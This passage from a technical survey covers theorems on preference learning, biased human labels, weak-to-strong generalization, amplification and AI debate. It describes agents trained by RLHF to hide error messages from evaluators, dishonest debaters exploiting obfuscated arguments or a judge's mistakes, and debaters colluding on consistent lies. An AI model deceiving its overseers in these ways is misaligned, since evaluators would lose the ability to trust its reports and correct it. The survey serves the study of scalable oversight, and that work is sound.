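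The lower bound is also pessimistic about tasks where quality improves by degrees. Suppose the quality of π_ref's responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each round of training shifts the curve up by 1 without narrowing it. Each policy then has a coefficient of about 2.7 relative to the one before. After six rounds, the policy's coefficient relative to π_ref is about 4 × 10^15, although no round had to find responses that were rare under the previous policy. This works only if each new policy's responses vary in quality as much as the previous policy's, and it doesn't help find a hidden response that has no slightly worse responses leading up to it.

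Developers can also use responses from outside the model, which the bound does not cover because it counts responses sampled from the model. A person or a different system could supply a good response that the model would almost never generate.

### What the labels have to get right

When developers collect new comparisons during training, coverage is no longer fixed by π_ref. Step 3 may still be true of the original dataset, but developers can collect the data it lacks. They can also catch some mistakes that no fixed dataset would reveal. In the earlier example where extra thoroughness eventually made answers worse, the offline learner confidently chose a response with reward −1 over one with reward 1. Annotators comparing those two responses would prefer the better one about 88% of the time.

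Xie and colleagues hope that online exploration could take models past human ability. The theorems support that hope where people can recognise good responses that they could not have produced. In those cases, the theorems are a strong reply to the argument about data coverage, though the amount of data needed depends on how hard such responses are to find.

Every theorem in this section assumes that the feedback is correct apart from random noise. The theorems for XPO and on-policy DPO assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true reward. The guarantees for circular preferences treat people's choice probabilities themselves as the standard. Foster and colleagues allow the feedback to come from a person or from a program such as a proof checker, but its average must equal the true reward in either case. Ye and colleagues note that annotators may be unrepresentative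 or make mistakes through lack of time or care, which they give as one reason to keep a KL penalty even when fresh feedback is available.

Collecting more comparisons can't correct mistaken preferences. Kim and colleagues point out that if the feedback isn't exact, training converges to the preferences of whoever gives it. If people choose the worse of two responses 60% of the time, the learned reward will converge to a difference of about 0.4 in favor of the worse response, and each new batch of comparisons will make that estimate more certain.

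## Theorems about labels that are systematically wrong

On tasks that people can't judge well, correct labels matter more than coverage, because collecting more comparisons doesn't fix the labels when people consistently prefer the worse response.

### How bias gets into a certificate

Write the evaluators' reward as r* + b, where b is the amount by which they overrate a response (or underrate it, if b is negative). Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with r* + b in place of r*, so a learner's certificate is also about r* + b. Suppose it guarantees that the learned policy π̂ falls short of a comparator π* by at most ε in the evaluators' terms:

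E_π*[r* + b] − E_π̂[r* + b] ≤ ε

Rearranging this gives a bound on the true shortfall:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε + E_π̂[b] − E_π*[b]

More comparisons shrink ε but don't change b. If evaluators overrate every response by the same amount, the two b terms cancel. The harm comes from overrating what π̂ does or underrating what π* does. Underrating is a particular risk when π* is beyond-human, since people may mark down a good strategy they don't understand.

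For example, suppose π_ref gives each of two responses half the time, so a policy that always gives one of them has C = 2. One response is correct, with r* = 1 and b = 0. The other is convincing but wrong, with r* = 0 and b = 1.5. Evaluators value them at 1 and 1.5, so they prefer the wrong one 62% of the time. A typical 95% confidence interval for the wrong response's lead runs from 0.1 to 0.9 after 100 comparisons and from 0.46 to 0.54 after 10,000. The data covers both responses equally well, so a pessimistic learner applies no extra penalty to the wrong one and chooses it with more confidence as comparisons accumulate. The evaluators value that choice 0.5 above the correct response, although its true reward is 1 lower.

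Bias doesn't always do this much damage. If r* and b are independent across responses and each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top-rated thousandth of responses beat the average by about 4.8 in rating and about 2.4 in true reward, so half of the apparent gain is real. But if b has a heavier upper tail than r*, the top-rated responses will mostly be ones that people badly overrate.

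The comparisons can't show which of these cases applies, because choices depend only on the sum r* + b. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that someone's behaviour can't be split uniquely into what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. The learner needs some assumption about what counts as a mistake, and it can't get that assumption from behaviour alone.

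### What it costs to be pessimistic about b

A pessimistic learner could treat b as unknown and assume the worst about it, but someone would have to supply a bound on b. If b lies between −B and B for every response, the certificate becomes ε + 2B. In the example, B is 1.5, so the learner can certify only that its choice is within 3 + ε of the best response, even though the two responses differ by only 1.

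This kind of pessimism doesn't change the learner's choice either, because subtracting the same allowance from every response doesn't change their order. To change the choice, the allowance has to differ between responses. Suppose an expert could say that b is at most 0.2 in size for the correct response but between 0 and 2 for the convincing one. The lowest possible true rewards would then be 0.8 and −0.5, and the learner would switch to the correct response. But an expert who knows which responses are likely to fool people has already done much of the judging.

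Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a limit on average error instead. They assume that the reward the learner optimizes correlates with the true reward over the ordinary behaviour of a base policy. In their traffic example, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short commutes as long as people drive normally. They prove that the gain in the optimized reward, minus a χ² penalty, gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward. For single responses, with correlation ρ and both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

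true gain ≥ (judged gain − √((1 − ρ²)(C − 1))) / ρ

Here are the figures for ρ = 0.9, when judged quality follows a bell curve and the policy keeps only the best-rated responses.

| Share of responses kept | C | Judged gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 20 | 2.06 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.67 | −1.86 |

The formula again includes the coverage coefficient, but not the number of comparisons. With labels this biased, no amount of data is enough to certify that a policy with C = 100 beats the base policy. This is the worst case. If true and judged quality follow a joint bell curve, keeping the best-rated 1% gives a true gain of about 2.4. Someone also has to know ρ, which requires the true reward for a sample of ordinary responses.

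Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish their problem, a wrong reward, from the problem of missing data in offline learning. The same penalty helps with both.

### Limits on how many labels are wrong

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let an attacker change up to a fraction η of the dataset in any way, and their method takes η as an input. When the data covers every feature well, the method fits the reward model to the fraction 1 − η of comparisons that it fits best, and the remaining shortfall is almost proportional to η. When coverage is weaker, they add pessimism, and their best bound then grows with √η, multiplied by a coverage ratio and by d^(3/2) for d features. With 10 features, a one-step task, a coverage ratio of 1 and constants left out, this bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only if η is below one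 in 100,000.

Discarding the comparisons that fit worst makes sense if mistakes are rare and scattered. In the example of the convincing wrong answer, the correct choices are the 38% minority, so the method would discard them first.

Adding more evaluators doesn't remove a shared bias either. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies online learning over K rounds with M sources of labels, such as annotators or reward models. Each source's choice probabilities may differ from an ideal evaluator's by a total of at most ω over the K rounds. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the paper's algorithm has a total shortfall of at most √(K/M) + ω, and the paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of the two terms.

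With 10,000 rounds, four sources and ω = 50, the algorithm loses about 100 in total, while a learner that pools the labels as if they were unbiased can lose about 5,000. Allowing for bias is therefore worthwhile when there is only a little of it. But in the example with two responses, an ideal evaluator would choose the correct one 73% of the time, and the actual evaluators choose it 38% of the time. Comparing that pair in every round adds 0.35 to ω each time, or 3,500 over 10,000 rounds. Going from four sources to 400 would cut the √(K/M) term from 50 to 5 but leave the 3,500 unchanged. Since ω now grows in proportion to K, the average loss per round never shrinks.

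### Two worlds that differ only where labels fail

Gaikwad considers two possible worlds whose rewards differ only on a set of hard prompts, which make up a share α of all prompts. On those prompts labels favour the truly better response with probability ½ + s in one world and ½ − s in the other. Elsewhere they are coin flips. Let Δ be the average reward lost by using the policy that is best in the wrong world. The theorem is that after n comparisons any learner has, in one of the worlds, an expected shortfall of at least

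(Δ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4s · artanh(2s)

If 1% of prompts are hard and s = 0.1, this bound falls to about a third of its starting value after 1,200 comparisons and is close to zero by 10,000. The formula therefore describes a shortage of comparisons, not a permanent limit. Gaikwad also shows that flagging the hard prompts makes the shortage easier to overcome. About 230 comparisons, all on flagged prompts, then reduce the expected loss to 1% of Δ, although finding 230 hard prompts requires searching through about 23,000 prompts.

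However, the formula requires the labels to differ between the two worlds, and the paper's set-up doesn't ensure this. Suppose response A is better on hard prompts in one world, and people there choose the better response 60% of the time. In the other world, B is better, and people choose the better response only 40% of the time. People then choose A 60% of the time in both worlds. The paper's proposed simulation has this structure, since it reverses the reward on the hard prompts.

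The two worlds now produce identical labels, so no number of comparisons can tell them apart. Any learner loses at least Δ/2 on average in one of them. Flagging the hard prompts doesn't help, because the learner still wouldn't know whether the majority is right on those prompts. But if these are the only two possible worlds, one fully reliable judgment on a single hard prompt would be enough to identify the right one.

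### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

These results take b as given. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives it from what evaluators can see. In its model, evaluators see an incomplete record, form a belief about what happened, and choose according to the average value under that belief. Here b is the difference between that average and the true value.

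One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software while evaluators read its log. The agent can suppress error messages, and half of its attempts fail. A successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because nobody knows to fix it. On average, showing errors is worth 0.5 and hiding them is worth 0. When evaluators see an empty log, they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried, which is worth 0, so they value the empty log at −0.6. On average they rate the agent that hides errors at 2.7 and the one that shows them at 0.5, so RLHF trains the agent to hide errors. This would happen unless evaluators who saw an empty log thought a hidden failure was at least 83% likely.

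Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which people rate a policy above the truly best one and overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. They also define overjustification, in which a policy gives up true reward to stop people from underestimating it. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message, so an agent whose evaluators are suspicious prints a long log that they would rather not read.

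They prove that if what happened fully determines what evaluators see, and no policy is both best-rated and truly best, the best-rated policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof starts from the fact that average bias equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-rated one raises the rating and lowers the true reward, so average bias increases. That requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall.

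A learner that knew what evaluators believed could try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show exactly what it still couldn't determine from unlimited comparisons. It can't detect a change in the reward that leaves the average value under every belief the same. In the installation example, a success looks the same to evaluators whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If they think the two equally likely, a true value of 6 for both produces the same choices as 2 for an open success and 10 for one with suppressed errors. A learner that settled on 2 and 10 would suppress errors even though its model of the evaluators was exactly right. The feedback in the long-log example leaves no such ambiguity, and in such cases small mistakes in the model of evaluators' beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred reward.

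Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four versions of these examples with simulated evaluators. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained in that case.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) models evaluators' beliefs about a limited set of features, such as whether a proof is correct, because nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible course of events. If a learner knew that evaluators mistook a convincing wrong answer for a correct one, it could treat their choice as evidence that they value correctness rather than that particular answer. The ambiguity about what they value disappears if their beliefs about the examples they see vary enough to separate all the combinations of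 features that can occur. The learner's model of their beliefs doesn't need to be exact, as long as it can represent every reward and pattern of feedback that the true model allows. Lang and Forré propose that future experiments try building such models from the internal representations of large AI models.

This is one way to learn something true from false judgments in preference data. Instead of correct judgments, it requires knowledge of how people misjudge, which may be almost as hard to get on a beyond-human task.

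### Mistaken beliefs about the agent

People can also see everything that happened and still misjudge what the agent will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly and much worse for one that doesn't. Labelers who overrate the car will teach it to drive near the cliff, while those who underrate it will keep a very capable car on the slow road. Underrating is the more likely mistake with a system whose abilities people haven't yet understood.

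Their theorem shows that if labelers misjudge the value of one action in one situation by δ, and otherwise hold the beliefs that would lead to the best trained policy, the mistake lowers the resulting policy's total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the loss is at most 2, out of a possible total of 20 if each step's reward is between 0 and 1. The proof assumes noiseless comparisons of single steps and a policy that stores a separate choice for every situation. It therefore doesn't cover neural networks, where a mistake about one situation could change behaviour in others.

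In a small grid simulation with cliffs, they made an agent slip at random and varied how often the simulated labelers expected it to slip. At a 50% slip rate, labelers who expected that rate produced an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labelers who expected no slips. At a 10% slip rate, however, labelers who expected no slips did better than those who expected the true rate (3.1 against 1.5). They also found that a short video of good or bad driving had a small but statistically significant effect on people's choices between driving styles. Showing labelers what the current system can do is therefore an easy way to reduce this kind of error, but it can't help them with responses they don't know how to judge.

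### Which errors a student inherits

The bias decomposition assumes that the learner reproduces the evaluators' reward, including its errors, but a learner might not pick up some of those errors. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trained only on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. Researchers use this setup to imitate people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

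Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a simple inequality for models that predict a number:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student's and supervisor's errors are their mean squared differences from the truth, and the misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. The student's guaranteed improvement over the labels grows with the misfit.

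The result relies on four assumptions:

- Error is measured by squared loss.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that it can also learn any weighted average of two of them. This holds if training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network.
- The true function is in that set.
- The student finds the function in the set that fits the supervisor's labels best.

In the proof, the student is the point in the convex set closest to the supervisor, and the truth is another point in the set. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

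For instance, suppose the supervisor's squared error is 25, of which the student can represent 9 and can't represent 16. A linear student learns the first part but not the second, so its error is 9 and the misfit is 16. If the student could represent all of the supervisor's errors, the misfit would be 0 and it would copy them all. A good student must therefore be able to represent the truth but not the supervisor's mistakes.

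Charikar and colleagues also allow for a limited number of labels and a truth that is only nearly in the set, which adds error terms. Later work relaxes the assumptions further. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to other losses, including the one usually used to train classifiers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops the convexity assumption and the requirement that the student can represent the truth. Its version of the inequality averages over the randomness of training and has an extra error term, which vanishes if the student predicts the average of all the supervisors that could have produced it.

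That condition clarifies which errors disappear. Suppose every supervisor that training might produce overrates a certain kind of response by 0.3 on average, and individual supervisors vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.4. A supervisor's mean squared error on those responses is then 0.25. A student that learned the average supervisor would reduce this to 0.09 by removing the individual variation, leaving only the shared bias.

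If an annotator's mistakes depend on how tired they were, a student model has little to learn those mistakes from, because nothing in the response reveals the tiredness. If annotators favour long or confident answers, a language model can easily represent both properties, and it will learn the preference. The same applies to convincing wrong answers, because a capable model can probably learn whatever reliably convinces people. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses supervisors and data that share a misleading pattern, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of bird in photographs. Weak-to-strong generalization can fail in this setting, although the paper proposes a remedy.

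More labels can even undo the filtering. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear models in which student and teacher have the same capacity and both train until they fit their data exactly. The student outperforms its teacher only when the number of labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels it learns too little, and with too many it also learns the teacher's noise.

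These theorems also concern average error on a fixed distribution, whereas training a policy against a reward model pushes it toward responses that the model overrates. By the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound, a policy with C = 100 can be overrated by up to 5 on average when the mean squared error is 0.25, and still by up to 3 when the error is cut to 0.09. Filtering therefore makes a reward model safer to optimize, but both coverage and correct labels are still needed.

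### A supervisor's accuracy is not its value

If a student inherits only some of its supervisor's errors, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to learn from. For example, one supervisor might have a squared error of 10, of which the student can represent 1, while another has a squared error of 4, all of which the student can represent. If the student can also represent the truth, it ends up with an error of 1 after learning from the first supervisor and 4 after learning from the second.

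Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that when a linear student learns from several supervisors at once, the supervisors' accuracy doesn't determine the student's. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. Choosing or weighting supervisors by their own accuracy can therefore be a poor strategy, and comparing how their errors overlap doesn't fix it.

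A developer also can't find the best supervisor by studying unlabelled examples. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are the same in both. Learning from one supervisor raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, any method of deciding whether the student improves on that supervisor has at least a 50% chance of being wrong in one of the worlds.

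A modest number of correct labels closes the gap. The number needed to choose well among supervisors depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, not on how many features the student has. There are always fewer such differences than supervisors, so with five supervisors there are at most four, even if the student is a very large network. This is encouraging for a developer who can get careful expert judgments on a few examples. But choosing the best mixture of supervisors doesn't remove an error that they all share and the student can represent. The correct labels must also come from someone who can judge the task.

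## Theorems about judges assisted by AI

People who can't judge a task alone may be able to judge it with help from AI, which allows a different form of guarantee. The theorems about preference data compare the learned policy with another policy, and they guarantee little unless the data covers that other policy. Theorems about assisted evaluators instead compare a system's answer with the one a person would reach after checking everything relevant, however long that took, and they do not involve the coverage coefficient C.

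A satisfiability problem shows how a weak judge can supervise a much stronger system. The task is to decide whether some variables can be set to true or false so that a given list of conditions is met. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 settings. Nobody knows a method that always finds a solution in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. But checking a proposed solution takes only one pass through the list. If a system presents a solution, the judge can therefore be certain whether it is correct. If the system reports that no solution exists, there is usually no check that simple. A second system can then help by looking for a solution that would prove the first one wrong. If the second system would find and show any solution that existed, its failure to show one proves that there is none.

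### A person with many assistants

Iterated amplification gives people help from copies of the model they are training. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, apply it to answering questions:

1. A person takes a question and asks the model several subquestions whose answers would help.
2. Copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the results into an answer to the original question.
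3. The model trains to give that answer directly.
4. The process repeats with the improved model.

At first the model's answers are useless, so it learns only what the person can work out alone. The person can then use the model's answers to tackle slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer those too. If every question splits into three, ten further rounds bring the model close to what a team of people would conclude after working through 59,049 small questions. Amplification aims to match that team's conclusion, although the trained model may reach its answers quite differently.

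The main assumption is that a person assisted by several copies of the model can compare options better than one copy can on its own. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, a person might ask the copies to estimate costs, passenger numbers and risks, and then decide how much each matters. If the resulting comparisons are even slightly better than those of a single copy, the model can learn from them.

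Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. They replaced the person with a program that could split each question. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. These experiments don't show whether people can split up real questions.

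Amplification also needs a kind of coverage, because the training questions have to include the subquestions that come up along the way as well as the questions people care about. One of the tasks asks where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of a fixed shuffle. To answer for 32 repetitions, the program asks two subquestions about 16 repetitions. A model trained only on questions about 32 or more repetitions might answer those subquestions badly, so Christiano and colleagues made sure that shorter questions came up often enough. On a real task, developers would have to anticipate which subquestions people will ask.

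### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a zero-sum contest between two AI systems. Each system answers the same question, and then they take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the debater that said the most useful true things. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose the question is how many of the roughly 10^60 numbers below 2^200 are prime. The first debater states a total and how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the second debater says which. The first debater then divides that half in the same way. After 200 rounds they disagree about a single number. To settle the question, the judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the total it was split from, and test whether the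 last number is prime, which a computer can do quickly.

Irving and colleagues use complexity classes to describe which questions a judge can settle with help. A polynomial-time judge working alone can settle questions in P. If someone else supplies a solution to check, the judge can settle questions in NP, such as whether a satisfiability problem has a solution. With polynomially many rounds of debate and optimal play, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponential time.

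The proof uses the standard fact that any question in PSPACE can be written as "is there a first statement such that, for every reply, there is a second statement such that…", with a polynomial-time check at the end. The answer is yes exactly when the first debater has a winning strategy.

Optimal play is a strong assumption. In the prime-counting example, an honest debater using the method that Irving and colleagues cite would need about 2^100 steps, or 10^30, to compute the true total. They accept that no practical system will play optimally, and only hope that nearly optimal debaters would be honest. They also know of no theory showing that training debaters against each other will converge to optimal play. For example, both debaters might become honest and lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer need it, so that the first to start lying again would win.

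### Limiting the honest debater's work

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, design debates in which an honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires. They treat a task as a long computation that sometimes requires human judgment. One debater writes out the computation, the other may point to a step it disputes, and the judge consults people about that step alone. For a task with T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T·log T steps, or about 20 million for a million-step task. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

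The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the task. To check a contract, people would read the same small number of sentences whether it had ten pages or a thousand. But the number of judgments can still be large if people's answers vary at random, because the judge then has to estimate how often they would agree with the disputed step. In the protocol as stated in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), this estimate takes about 20 million independent judgments even when the result is only mildly sensitive to people's answers.

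Complexity theorists have long known how a single powerful prover can convince a weak verifier, but their main theorems fail when the computation consults a black box such as human judgment. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids this problem by having two provers, the debaters, compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops an alternative for such computations that needs only one prover.

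The two-debater protocol requires the debaters to be able to write out their reasoning so fully that people could, with enough time, check all of it. A debater defending a piece of software would have to explain why every part of it works. The theorem therefore covers only answers that people could confirm if they reflected for a very long time.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debaters can avoid most of that writing by stating a few subclaims and expanding only the disputed one, as in the prime-counting example. But this gives a dishonest debater a way to win, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a number x that is the product of two very large primes.

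Both debaters can quickly learn from a standard test that x is not prime, but no fast way to find its factors is publicly known. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten intervals, and claims of each one that it contains no factor of x. The honest debater knows that one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which, so it has to guess. If the debate goes through six levels of ten claims each, guessing finds the flaw in about one debate in a million. In the rest, the judge sees a true statement at the end and declares the dishonest debater the winner.

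The problem came up in earlier experiments with debate, which Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

### Prover–estimator debate

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lets the honest side express uncertainty about where a flaw lies. Its inventors first posted it in 2025, and a version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem. It works as follows:

1. One debater, the prover, answers a question. The other, the estimator, says how likely it is that the claim in question is true. The prover earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from that probability.
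2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination at random and works out whether the whole claim would then be true. On average, the prover gains if these new probabilities disagree with the estimator's earlier one in the direction the prover named, and loses if they disagree in the other direction.
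4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. After d levels, human judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

In the example with x, the estimator gives x almost no chance of being prime, then gives each interval a 10% chance of containing the factor. These probabilities are consistent, since they imply that one subclaim is false. The prover can gain much only by choosing a subclaim whose estimate is badly wrong, and it hasn't located the factor either. It will probably choose a true subclaim that the estimator gave 90%. One level further down, the error is probably only about 1%.

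An honest prover needs its argument to be stable. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being misjudged, the whole claim has at most a probability ρε. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be misjudged to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. An argument that depends on all ten of its steps has ρ = 10, because ten risks of 1% can add up to 10%.

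If an honest prover can answer every subquestion and has a ρ-stable way of splitting the claims, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator. For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits the average payoff to

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that more computing by the estimator makes smaller. A prover that is right on only 80% of questions therefore earns at most about 80% of what an honest one can. If the conditions hold on nearly every question and η is ε/ρ^(d+1), the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly once neither debater can gain much by changing its strategy. In that analysis the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds to it.

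Stability also determines how many debates training needs. With ten subclaims, six levels and ρ = 4, the difference between true and false answers starts to show after about 4,000 debates, while guessing would take a million. If ρ = 10, training needs as many debates as guessing.

The bound on the estimator's calls to the prover's model can be enormous, although it doesn't depend on the size of the prover's network. In the same example with ρ = 4, the bound for getting 95% of answers right is more than 10^24 calls, leaving out constants. It grows as 2^(3q), so the method is practical only if each claim splits into very few parts. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists, because the procedure it uses to construct one needs the correct answers, so nobody could run that procedure.

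Without stability, the limit on a dishonest prover's payoff still holds, but an honest prover may lose. The estimator can be slightly wrong about many subclaims, and in an unstable argument those small errors can change the conclusion. The protocol then rejects some true claims, which is safer than accepting false ones. Even with stability, the guarantee holds on average over questions and doesn't ensure the right verdict in each debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a full safety case based on debate would have to fill many other gaps.

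### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true arguments to use. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that the bridge is unsafe with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was the cause, though nobody asked about the cause. In a model of doubly-efficient debate, they show that a debater can slant many of its reports, each by too little for an opponent to challenge successfully. Together, these reports can reveal a good deal about the question nobody asked, with little effect on the debater's chance of winning.

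As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a consistent slant across several rounds. This limits the particular strategy they study but gives the judge more work.

### Whether debaters can learn to win

Even if a winning strategy exists, training has to find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In each round, a Proposer answers a question and argues for its answer, and a Responder argues against it. Both debaters see the judge's verdict but never the correct answer. They also don't know beforehand which arguments will convince the judge, only that the judge belongs to a certain class of judges, each of whom would reach the right answer if both sides argued perfectly.

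In one of their examples, the same question comes up in every round. The Proposer chooses one of two possible answers and one of two arguments. The first argument leads the judge to the correct answer whatever the Responder says, while the second leads the judge to adopt the Responder's answer. Suppose the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, and the Responder gives the same wrong answer. The Proposer wins, so it has no reason to change and repeats the mistake forever. If the Proposer picks its first answer and argument at random, this happens a quarter of the time.

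A Responder that agrees with the Proposer is optimal by the standard criterion of worst-case losses, even though agreeing seems to defeat the purpose of debate. A Proposer that argues perfectly wins every round against any Responder, so all Responders have the same number of losses in the worst case. Lechner and colleagues suggest using regret instead, which doesn't count losses that the Responder couldn't have avoided. A Responder that minimizes regret always contradicts the Proposer here, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the two debaters' combined regret.

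That combined regret can still be large. In another example, the answers to most questions are known, but to win the debate the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments the judge will accept. Earlier rounds don't help it guess, so against a strong Responder any Proposer may lose half of these debates. The answer to one other question is unknown, but the judge always gives the right verdict on it, so a single attempt reveals the answer.

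A Proposer that only minimizes its worst-case regret can ignore that verdict. If it makes a new guess each time the special question comes up, it loses half of those debates, which is no worse than the rate at which it unavoidably loses on the other questions. If the special question comes up in all T rounds, the Proposer gives T/2 wrong answers on average, whereas debaters that cooperate to answer correctly give at most one.

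This shows that opposed debaters can fail even when both are optimal in this sense, but not that they must fail. A Proposer that remembered the verdict on the special question would have the same worst-case regret and would make at most one mistake on that question.

It is also unclear how developers could train debaters to cooperate in this way. Nobody observes which answers are wrong, so developers can't directly reward the debaters for avoiding wrong answers. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but warned that the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent.

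For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, d, as the largest number of mistakes that an unfavourable series of questions and verdicts can force. The best deterministic strategy makes at most d mistakes over any number of rounds if d is finite, but every deterministic strategy can make any number of mistakes if d is infinite.

These results assume that the judge always responds to arguments as expected. If the judge gets k rounds wrong, then for some classes of judges the debaters must make on the order of d·k mistakes. The proof uses a single yes-or-no question and 4d possible arguments. If the answer is yes, exactly one argument convinces the judge of it, and if the answer is no, none does. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so if the judge is reliable, they can try them all in 2d rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no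 during those rounds, they make d mistakes.

Now suppose the judge may wrongly dismiss the decisive argument k times. The debaters have to try every argument k + 1 times before they can rule out the answer yes. For d = 10 and k = 100, that takes 2,020 rounds, and if they keep alternating, about 1,010 of their answers are wrong. No strategy can reduce the number of mistakes below the order of d·k in this example. For any class of judges with a finite d, some strategy makes at most 16kd mistakes on average.

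In ordinary online learning, the learner sees a label for each question after answering it. If k labels are wrong, the best methods make at most about k + √(kL) + L mistakes, ignoring constants, where the Littlestone dimension L plays the same role as d. For L = 10 and k = 100, this is about 140. Over 10,000 rounds, if 1% of labels were wrong, the error rate would be about 1.4%, whereas if 1% of verdicts in a debate were wrong, it could be about 10%. Each label is evidence about the right answer, so the many correct labels outweigh the few wrong ones. In the debate example, only rounds with the decisive argument could reveal that the answer is yes, and the judge gets those rounds wrong.

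Random misjudgments can also be very damaging. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which debaters with a reliable judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If the judge gives the wrong answer in a random third of rounds, the verdicts become no more informative than coin flips, and half of the debaters' answers are wrong.

### What the guarantees need in place of coverage

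The debate theorems don't require a dataset that contains beyond-human answers, but they rely on people to judge small questions correctly. As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. If people consistently misjudge a small question, the theorem still holds, but the answer it supports may be wrong.

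A judge's error on a single question can decide the debate if the dishonest debater knows about it. In the prime-counting debate, suppose the judge is wrong about only one of the 10^60 numbers, believing it is prime when it isn't. The first debater can claim one prime too many and, at every division, place the extra one in the half that contains that number. The second debater correctly identifies the false count each time, but the judge still decides the last round wrongly.

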